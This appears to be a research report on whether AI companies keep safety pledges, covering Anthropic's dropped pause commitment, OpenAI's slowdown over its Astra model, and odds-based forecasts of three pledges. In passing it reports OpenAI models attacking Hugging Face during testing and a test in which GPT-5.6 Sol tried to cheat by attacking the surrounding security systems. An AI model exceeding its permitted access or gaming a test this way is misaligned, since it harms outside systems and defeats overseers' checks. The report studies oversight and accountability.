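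The sample is small and leaves out nine signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung Electronics. The index shows whether a framework existed in June 2026, not whether it appeared on time. A company can also keep its promise to publish a framework even if the framework is weak. The institute reports that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

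### Evidence that companies don't publish

All these checks depend mainly on what companies choose to reveal. A company can look worse than it is if it stays silent, as in the White House study, but it can also look better than it is, because it decides which evidence outsiders see.

An outside evaluator may see much more than the public does. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where unpublished evidence influenced its conclusions, which helps outsiders judge to what extent they could have reached the same view themselves. METR also took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, which readers couldn't yet see.

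A long public report can't replace this kind of access. Anthropic chose what to include in its August 2026 report, which runs to 186 pages, according to the guide *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The report covers automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.

Someone who rates a pledge from the public text alone could therefore judge it more harshly or more leniently than an evaluator who has read the withheld passages. Anthropic had the index's highest grade for sharing information, a B+, so the problem may well be larger at companies that disclose less.

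Evaluators who can read internal records could settle many of the pledges that a tracker would otherwise have to mark "cannot be checked", such as promises about internal testing or access to model weights. But when they depend on the company for access, it may not show them the records that bear on a particular pledge. A report that a company skipped a promised test is also much less useful once the model is on the market. When an evaluator reports on a pledge, the entry should record what the evaluator was able to see, whether the company redacted anything, and whether the evaluator thinks the redactions hide something that would change the verdict. If the report doesn't address the pledge, the verdict should stay the same.

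## Testing the predictions on promises to pause

So far, trackers can most confidently rate promises to publish something or appoint someone. A pause pledge, in which a company promises to stop training or releasing a model until its safeguards are adequate, is a harder test of the reasoning from election research. Two companies recently had to decide what to do about such a pledge. Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026, and OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra that August.

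### What the predictors suggest

A pause pledge is a costly promise of self-restraint, exposed to competition, and the company usually judges the condition itself. Together with the political evidence, this suggests four expectations:

- A company will more often amend the pledge before it falls due than openly break it.
- It will keep the parts that require ordinary work, such as building safeguards and publishing reports, and drop the part that could stop a model.
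- It will give its rivals' behavior as the reason.
- If it does pause, the pause will be short, and something besides the pledge will also be pushing it to stop.

Nobody registered these expectations before the events, so they are easier to satisfy than real forecasts would be.

### Anthropic's pledge and its escape clause

In September 2023 Anthropic described the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "public commitment" to a framework that would "evolve over time". The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

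Anthropic was less tentative in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, where it welcomed the British government's support for such policies and called its "commitment to pause the scaling" perhaps the most notable aspect of its own policy.

The policy also contained an escape clause in a footnote. According to an analysis by Williams and Freund, published with the research organization GovAI, the 2023 clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the clause in the policy's second version, from October 2024, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

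In the change log for that version, Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but did not list the wider escape clause among the notable changes. Someone who relied on the change log would have thought the pledge was as strong as before.

Anthropic also amended a smaller pledge shortly before it would have applied. In 2023 it had promised to write its ASL-4 measures before reaching ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a related commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't emerge in clear groups. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards two months later, when ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

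It counts in Anthropic's favor that it put the stronger safeguards in place even though it wasn't sure its models had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the old policy. Many teams had to cooperate, including some with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal made that easier. Karnofsky is an insider and is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Still, this is evidence that a conditional pledge can change what a company does when it requires work rather than a pause.

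### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause and divided its remaining safeguards into two groups. The first contains those it will follow regardless of what its rivals do, including maintaining its ASL-3 protections. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic moved one safeguard, security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model, into the recommendations. It also added regular Risk Reports and a Roadmap of nonbinding goals.

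Two promises to delay remain, but both depend on competitors. One applies if Anthropic has a clear lead. The other applies if every rival with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then delay its own models until it can make an equally strong case. The company warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether either condition had been met.

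Anthropic also amended its pledge when the condition was getting close. On 10 February, it announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the policy's next threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a more demanding one and dropped the obligation. The company was probably not reacting to that one model, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway and Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year.

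Anthropic has revised the policy four more times without restoring the pause commitment. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought pausing was appropriate. In the July version, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. By the standards of election research, this is a vague promise, because outsiders can't observe how strongly a company considers something.

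Some of the revisions strengthened oversight. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. In May, Anthropic broadened its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to include those about as destructive as COVID-19, where before it covered only far more destructive ones. But a model now meets the threshold only if it can substitute for a world-leading specialist, whereas before it only had to help a team significantly.

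### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

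Anthropic gave two further reasons in its announcement. The first was that its tests had become too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, since its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but even a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. The second was that it might need some safeguards that no single company could put in place. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

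The collective-action argument is reasonable, but it has two weaknesses. Any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make it, so it offers little protection against self-serving judgment. The collective-action problem was also foreseeable in 2023, as the original escape clause suggests. In the experiments on threats of war, audiences forgave a reversal that rested on new information, but Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

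Karnofsky relies more on the argument that the old policy created bad incentives. Crossing one of its higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, potentially for years. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. This is a serious problem for any pause pledge if whoever makes it also judges whether its condition has been met, but it could equally be a reason to let somebody else judge.

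Critics, including Oliver Habryka, say Anthropic broke a promise. Its defenders can answer that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, though Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Anthropic's 2023 statement about its "commitment to pause" supports the critics, because it presented the pause as a central feature of the policy.

A tracker would best rate the pledge "amended", because Anthropic withdrew it before declaring that a model had met the condition for a pause. That verdict relies on the company's own assessments of its models. It also doesn't settle whether Anthropic acted wrongly. Someone who took a job there because of the pledge could reasonably feel misled, even though the pledge never required a pause.

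Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

Candor helps anyone trying to predict what the company will do. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, so they lost little from the rewrite, though people who had relied on the pledge lost more. Williams and Freund also accept that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a public promise.

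Anthropic also had options other than an open-ended pause or no pause at all. Williams and Freund suggest it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. It could also have promised a short, fixed delay. OpenAI's experience that summer suggests that a leading company can withstand one.

### OpenAI's slowdown over Astra

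In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that if a model reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

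On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had these abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

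Eleven days later, OpenAI described a broader slowdown. For two weeks, it had stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitored.

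The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so suspending it delayed those versions more than Astra itself.

| What OpenAI wrote in 2025 | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
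| It would "halt further development" at Critical until it had specified adequate standards | It paused Astra work that fell short of stricter controls and continued other Astra work |
| It would have sufficient safeguards during development | It isolated training and testing, restricted network access and monitored Astra whenever it used tools |
| It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | It announced a rewrite on 18 August, then rated Astra Critical using the 2025 definition |
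| It would have sufficient safeguards before release | It judged the safeguards sufficient and restricted the strongest cyber abilities |
| It could lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | It did not invoke this exception in its announcements |

Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends partly on when the pledge fell due. If it fell due on 7 August, "partially fulfilled" seems the fairest verdict, because the company promised a halt and carried out a selective slowdown. If it fell due only when OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, the company could say it had already specified its standards, so there was nothing left to halt. OpenAI deserves credit for acting 25 days before it was certain, because a company that wanted to avoid its pledge could have kept testing and said nothing.

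The wording also made the pledge fairly easy to satisfy. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" standards, which it can do by writing them. A separate requirement to have sufficient safeguards in place during development is stronger, but OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient and can reject the recommendations of an internal advisory group.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds. New evidence is a good reason to improve a document written largely before such models existed, but anyone judging OpenAI's conduct over Astra should use the 2025 text.

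OpenAI released Astra later in September. It had planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first, then extend access to more people doing defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. These restrictions had a commercial cost, though a much smaller one than withholding the model would have had.

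OpenAI published some evidence that the delay had been useful. In tests using jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

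The refusal figure means Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, although other safeguards might have caught those. OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough. The Midas Project, an outside group, also disputed how OpenAI reported its conclusions, complaining that the company assigned Astra no risk tiers under its regulatory framework.

### The pledge or the Hugging Face attack

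OpenAI had another reason to stop besides its framework. In July, other OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face during testing, and the company had to prevent another attack whether or not it had made a pledge. Because Astra was not involved in that attack, it is possible to partly separate the framework's influence from the attack's.

The two-week training pause seems to have been mainly a response to the attack. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused this training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its systems. Immediately after the attack, before it announced its concern about Astra, it had also stopped some models from running in its research clusters.

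The pledge is more likely to have caused the restrictions specific to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. After the finding of 7 August, the company extended monitoring from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools, and applied its strictest security requirements to all work on the model.

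It is harder to tell why OpenAI suspended the largest run. OpenAI gave both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for its overall slowdown, and the new security requirements addressed both. Most likely, the attack caused the broad pause, while the framework shaped what OpenAI did about Astra and gave the company a public standard to meet. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long it would have waited with only one of these reasons.

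The episode also partly tests Karnofsky's February prediction that no frontier company would pause or slow development "by a significant amount" because of this sort of policy. Six months later, OpenAI slowed down alone and cited its policy. But the slowdown lasted weeks, covered only part of OpenAI's work and followed an embarrassing attack, so Karnofsky could fairly say the prediction still stands.

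### Weakened pledges at other companies

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. Reviewers for the institute's index called this a "moving goalpost".

The evidence for this finding ended on 3 June 2026, two months before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. It therefore shows how companies had changed the text of their pledges, but not how OpenAI behaved when its pledge was tested. OpenAI still carried out part of the pledge, even though it had weakened it.

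The finding is hardest to assess for Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", and said it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. It praised Meta's framework for giving more detail on how the company identifies risks, and didn't mention pausing in its recommendations for Meta. A tracker would need to compare the old and new wording before marking either company's pledge as "amended", because adding an exception for reckless rivals, for example, weakens a pledge much less than deleting the pledge does.

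The four companies' retreat fits the expectation that competition leads companies to amend costly promises, but the four cases aren't independent confirmations of it. Williams and Freund pointed out that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and worried that others would use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own.

### Whether companies could pause together

If companies abandon pause pledges because their rivals won't pause, a joint pledge is the obvious remedy. An example with invented figures shows how it could work. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to company A and the second is its value to company B.

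| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. A joint pledge with a penalty of more than 1 for breaking it would solve the problem, because a company that continued while the other paused would then get less than 3.

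But Karnofsky doubts that the AI race fits this model, even though Anthropic officially attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Suppose B is behind and values racing at 2, because it might still win, but a joint pause at only 1, because it would stay behind. B would refuse to sign. A joint pledge can help companies that all want to slow down and don't trust each other, but it can't make a company want to slow down.

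All four companies that weakened their own pause pledges had also signed the Seoul commitments, either directly or through a parent company. This joint promise to hold back dangerous models had no penalty, and it evidently didn't stop them from revising their individual policies.

A stronger agreement would need a way to check compliance. Anthropic says it often can't tell what safeguards its competitors have, and a company that suspects its rivals of secretly continuing development has a reason to do the same. Outside evaluators with access to several companies could reduce this problem.

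Interest in a coordinated slowdown grew during 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's July index, the AI researcher David Krueger welcomed chief executives' "gestures towards coordinating a pause or slowdown", but complained that they still weren't telling the public how urgent the risk was. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. In its report on the suit, the Associated Press added that Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

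Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, because such agreements can leave customers with less choice and higher prices. The plaintiffs would have to show an agreement, and several chief executives can say they favor a slowdown without having agreed on one. But even a weak lawsuit costs money and makes lawyers cautious, so it adds a penalty for keeping a promise, as in the Pentagon dispute discussed earlier.

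Some pledges carry more legal risk than others. A company that decides alone to delay its own model, as OpenAI did with Astra, makes no agreement with anyone. A written deal between rivals to delay their models carries the most risk. Anthropic's promise to delay if its competitors have strong safety measures probably falls in between, because the company made it alone but tied it to what others do. A law requiring all developers to pause under the same conditions would remove the need for a private agreement and would also bind companies that refused to sign one.

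### How the predictors did

| Predictor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep promises to act more reliably than promises to hold back | Supported: it kept its existing safeguards and dropped the pause | Partly supported: it did the security work and halted only some development |
| Outside competition makes restraint less likely | Supported: it gave this as its main reason | Not clearly supported: it slowed down while rivals continued |
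| More time gives a company more chances to abandon restraint | Consistent: the pledge lasted 29 months | Consistent: it had already weakened its pledge, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| A company that judges the condition will avoid declaring it met | Unclear: Karnofsky felt the pressure but saw no unreasonable decisions | Not supported: it raised the alarm before it was certain |
| A company pauses when continuing would also be costly | Untested | Supported: the Hugging Face attack made continuing risky |

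The difference between the companies may come mostly from how much each would have to sacrifice. Karnofsky thought Anthropic might have to stop for years to meet its highest security standards, whereas OpenAI could resume after several weeks of engineering. If so, competition matters most when a pledge could require a long or open-ended pause. The shorter pause also helps explain why OpenAI was willing to declare its Astra model Critical. The declaration didn't commit OpenAI to anything it thought impossible, and it let the company tell potential customers that Astra was exceptionally capable.

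Two cases can't separate these explanations. The companies differed in their leaders, finances, legal troubles and models, and OpenAI faced a crisis that Anthropic did not. The cases also came to light because both companies announced what they were doing. A company that quietly decided not to test a model for a dangerous ability, or quietly waited a month before releasing one, might not appear in the record.

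Anthropic's later conduct makes it even harder to measure the effect of a pause pledge. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment, it paused the general release of new advanced models to improve safety. So one company held back with a pause pledge in its policy, and another did so after removing most of its pledge. A pledge may still make a pause more likely or longer, but showing that would require cases in which similar companies faced similar dangers and only some of the companies had promised to stop.

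## Estimating the chance that a pledge will be kept

Companies have faced too few pause decisions to supply a rate of their own, but a reader can still combine what is known about them with the election research. The procedure has six steps:

1. Rewrite the pledge so that two people would reach the same verdict on it, and give it a due date. If the company named no date, choose a review date.
2. Take a starting rate from pledges of the same kind and convert it to odds.
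3. Multiply the odds by a factor for each way in which this case differs from the average. Note whether each factor comes from a study or from judgment.
4. Convert the odds back to a chance by dividing them by one plus themselves. This is the chance that the company does what the wording requires, assuming outsiders can tell.
5. Repeat the calculation with cautious and generous values.
6. Divide the result among five outcomes: kept, kept in letter only (the company meets the wording but defeats its purpose), amended before it fell due, broken, and impossible to tell.

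The factors labeled "judgment" below are rough guesses, which readers can replace with their own. The factors from studies describe political parties, so applying them to a company also always involves some judgment.

### Anthropic's next Risk Report

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, dates the latest one to 14 August 2026, so the next is due by 14 February 2027. A testable version of this promise would be: *By 14 February 2027, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering every model that was publicly available on a date no more than 30 days earlier.* The separate analyses that the policy also requires for some new models wouldn't count.

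This is a promise to do an ordinary task, so the starting rate is 56%, with a range of 45% to 75%.

| | Cautious | Central | Generous | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 45% | 56% | 75% | Studies |
| Starting odds | 0.82 | 1.27 | 3.00 | Calculation |
| Company can act alone | × 1 | × 1.9 | × 1.9 | Study |
| Law requires similar work | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 3 | Judgment |
| Cheap to keep, and a breach is easy to see | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 3 | Judgment |
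| Final odds | 1.8 | 9.7 | 51 | Calculation |
| **Chance** | **65%** | **91%** | **98%** | |

The factor of 1.9 comes from the earlier illustration, in which an overall rate of 56% is consistent with a rate of about 71% for parties governing alone. The odds are 1.27 for 56% and 2.45 for 71%, and 2.45 ÷ 1.27 = 1.9. The cautious column leaves out this factor because Anthropic's leaders can't always approve a report alone. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

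The cautious and generous columns change every value in the same direction at once, so the true chance probably lies well between them. The starting rate matters less here. Starting from the White House signatories' average of 64% for public reporting would give 93% instead of 91%.

Anthropic has published two Risk Reports, the first in February 2026. If the first came out on 24 February, when the policy requiring it took effect, the second followed 171 days later, ten days before the six-month deadline.

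Only one report has had a deadline, so its publication on time agrees with the estimate but barely tests it. Suppose a reader thought Anthropic's true chance of publishing on time was equally likely to be 91% or 56%. After one success, the probability that 91% is correct rises only from 50% to 62% (0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.56)).

The timing promise is worded the same in the April and July versions of the policy, but the coverage promise changed. In April, Anthropic wrote that a report would cover all publicly deployed models "at the time of its publication". On 8 July, five weeks before the second report, it allowed itself a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. The August report used 15 July, exactly 30 days before publication, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic said it could be more thorough if it didn't have to add very recent events at short notice. That is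 reasonable, but a tracker should still rate the timing promise "kept" and the original coverage promise "amended".

A report that meets the deadline but discloses little seems unlikely, though possible, because the reports so far have been substantive. According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that filters against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict from February. Mowshowitz was skeptical of the reports at first but now thinks they reveal a lot that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

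### OpenAI's promise to let assessors publish

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. They can publish their findings, within limits that vary by assessor.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions significantly affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board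 will receive the unredacted findings.

Transluce gave no publication date. Its six weeks should end in mid-January, so 30 April 2027 is a reasonable review date. The testable version is: *By 30 April 2027, Transluce publishes its report, and OpenAI has not blocked it or removed anything that the agreement doesn't allow it to remove.*

OpenAI has to cooperate with the assessor, which is an ordinary task, and not suppress results it dislikes, which requires restraint. The starting rate should therefore be between the 56% for ordinary tasks and the 40% to 50% for restraint.

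| | Cautious | Central | Generous | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 40% | 50% | 56% | Studies, with judgment on the mix |
| Starting odds | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.27 | Calculation |
| Two organizations must both act | × 0.64 | × 0.64 | × 1 | Study |
| Both have agreed to the same thing | × 1 | × 1.95 | × 1.95 | Study |
| Assessor can report interference | × 1.5 | × 3 | × 5 | Judgment |
| Earlier reviews came out under stricter terms | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 2 | Judgment |
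| Final odds | 0.64 | 5.6 | 25 | Calculation |
| **Chance** | **39%** | **85%** | **96%** | |

The first two factors come from coalition governments. The 0.64 is the odds for parties in coalitions (0.82, or a 45% chance) divided by the overall odds (1.27), and the 1.95 is the effect of another governing party making the same pledge. A six-week assessment isn't much like a coalition, so the cautious column leaves out the 1.95 for agreement and the generous column leaves out the 0.64 for needing a partner.

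The last factor has some precedent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR still published the report. These examples are encouraging, but the public might never learn of a review that a company blocked, so the precedents deserve only a small factor.

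Even if OpenAI follows the agreement exactly, the public may learn little from the report. The most worrying results might concern an internal-only model, or OpenAI might legitimately redact the evidence for an important conclusion. "Kept in letter only" should therefore get a large share of the probability. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assessment, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Its terms are stronger in that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

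The promise about publication is separate from Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" for evaluators. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the program falls well short of such access, and Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable. OpenAI told NPR it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A tracker should give the access promise its own entry, because OpenAI could let every assessor publish freely and still not keep that promise.

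### Google's promise to hold back a dangerous model

Google's promise comes from the Seoul commitments. That text is more useful for an estimate than Google's own safety framework because Google can't edit it alone. But Google sets its own danger thresholds, so it could weaken the promise without changing a word of the Seoul text. The testable version needs to fix the thresholds as well:

*Until 31 December 2027, if a Google model exceeds a danger threshold that the company had published by 5 December 2026, and Google can't bring the risk back below it, Google stops developing the model and doesn't release it.*

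The commitment has no end date, so 31 December 2027 is only a review date. The estimate applies only if a model exceeds a threshold by then. If none does, the pledge hasn't fallen due and the tracker should choose a new review date.

| | Cautious | Central | Generous | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 40% | 45% | 50% | Term-limit pledges |
| Starting odds | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.00 | Calculation |
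| Outside competition | × 0.61 | × 0.61 | × 1 | Study |
| Google DeepMind has weakened a related pledge | × 0.4 | × 0.6 | × 1 | Judgment |
| A short pause may be enough | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 3 | Judgment |
| Final odds | 0.16 | 0.45 | 3.0 | Calculation |
| **Chance** | **14%** | **31%** | **75%** | |

The factor of 0.61 is Schneider and Thomson's estimate for governments whose economies are more exposed to the world economy. The last factor is based on Astra, where OpenAI was able to resume after a few weeks of work. If Google's model needed years of new security work, even the cautious value of 1 might be too high.

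The result depends heavily on the starting rate. Using the lowest count of term-limit pledges, in which 7% were kept, would reduce the cautious estimate from 14% to about 2%. The range is so wide that quoting the 31% alone would be misleading. The calculation mainly shows that this pledge is much less reliable than the other two and isn't safe to rely on even under favorable assumptions.

Google also judges whether its own model has exceeded a threshold, which makes the pledge easier to avoid. The table has no factor for this because it mostly affects the share for "impossible to tell". If Google decided that its safeguards were just good enough, outsiders would probably see an ordinary release.

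### Dividing the estimates among five outcomes

The first step in dividing each estimate is to set aside the share of cases in which outsiders won't be able to tell what happened. For OpenAI, that share is 10%, which leaves 90%. Of that 90%, 85% is assigned to "kept" and "kept in letter only", which together make up about 76% of all cases. The remaining 14% covers "amended" and "broken".

| Outcome | Anthropic: Risk Report | OpenAI: Transluce's report | Google: holding back a model |
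|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 84% | 50% | 8% |
| Kept in letter only | 6% | 26% | 6% |
| Amended before it fell due | 4% | 8% | 23% |
| Broken | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Impossible to tell | 1% | 10% | 55% |

The divisions within each column are judgments, because no study has measured them for companies. They matter most for Google, where the calculated 31% applies to less than half of the cases. The estimated chance that Google will visibly keep its promise is the 14% in the first two rows.

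The estimate needs a separate share for amendment because a company, unlike a party, can rewrite a pledge on any day before it falls due. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it can publish a change on the day it takes effect. Most of its revisions in 2026 did not change the Risk Report's deadline, so the amendment share for that pledge is only 4%.

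The estimate gives amended pledges a separate share because counting them as broken would treat a company that openly changed its policy like one that ignored it, while counting them as kept would reward companies for rewriting pledges they were about to miss. This also lets people with different needs use the same estimate. Someone relying on the original promise can add "amended" to "broken", while a court applying the current text might care only about "broken".

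In the review of Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a leading company's danger threshold but seems harmless, the company will probably change the threshold or find another way around it. Mowshowitz also predicts that the company will probably treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. This is one observer's opinion, though it fits how Anthropic and OpenAI have behaved so far. It suggests that the 23% for Google would be too low for a model that Google considered harmless and too high for one that frightened its own staff.

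### Common errors

Counting one pledge as several can distort a company's score. Anthropic's policy lists five kinds of factual information, four analyses and three reviews of past decisions that belong in a Risk Report. If a tracker counted these as 12 pledges, one complete report would add 12 successes. A company that published the report and broke one other promise would score 92% (12 of 13) instead of 50% (1 of 2). The same problem arises with OpenAI's four assessors, because one decision by OpenAI's lawyers could affect all four reports.

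**Double-counting related predictors.** The factor for acting alone already covers most of the advantage of holding the top post. Anthropic's odds therefore shouldn't also be multiplied by 1.85, the factor for holding that post, even though its chief executive approves the Risk Reports. Doing so would raise the estimate from 91% to 95%. A reader who can't explain what a new factor adds to the existing ones should leave it out.

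Silence counts as a breach only when the company itself promised to publish something by a certain date, as Anthropic did. If Transluce has published nothing by 30 April, OpenAI may have blocked the report, or Transluce may be late. Whoever runs the tracker should ask both organizations and postpone the verdict unless one of them confirms that OpenAI interfered.

An estimate can be misleading if its rates come from pledges of a different kind. Starting Google's estimate at 56%, the rate for ordinary tasks, would raise it from 31% to 41%. Adding the factor of 1.9 for acting alone would raise it further, to 57%, although sole control probably makes a promise of restraint easier to break. Neither mistake is obvious from the final figure, so readers need to know which past pledges an estimate came from.

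### Scoring the estimates later

Once the pledges fall due, the Brier score measures how accurate the estimates were. It is the average, across all the pledges, of the squared difference between the estimated chance and the outcome, which is 1 if the company did what the wording required and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Anthropic publishes its report on time but OpenAI blocks Transluce's:

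- **Anthropic:** (0.91 − 1)² = 0.01
- **OpenAI:** (0.85 − 0)² = 0.72
- **Brier score:** (0.01 + 0.72) ÷ 2 = 0.37

This is worse than answering 50% both times, because confident mistakes are heavily penalized in the scoring. But two pledges are far too few to judge the method. An 85% estimate should be wrong about one time in seven, and distinguishing bad luck from overconfidence would take dozens of scored pledges.

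An amended pledge should count as 0 because the estimate was for the original wording. If a pledge is impossible to judge, the estimate that it would be kept can't be scored, but the forecast that it would be impossible to judge can be. For Google, that forecast is 55%. If a model appeared to exceed a threshold and nobody outside the company could establish what Google did, the forecast would score (0.55 − 1)² = 0.20.
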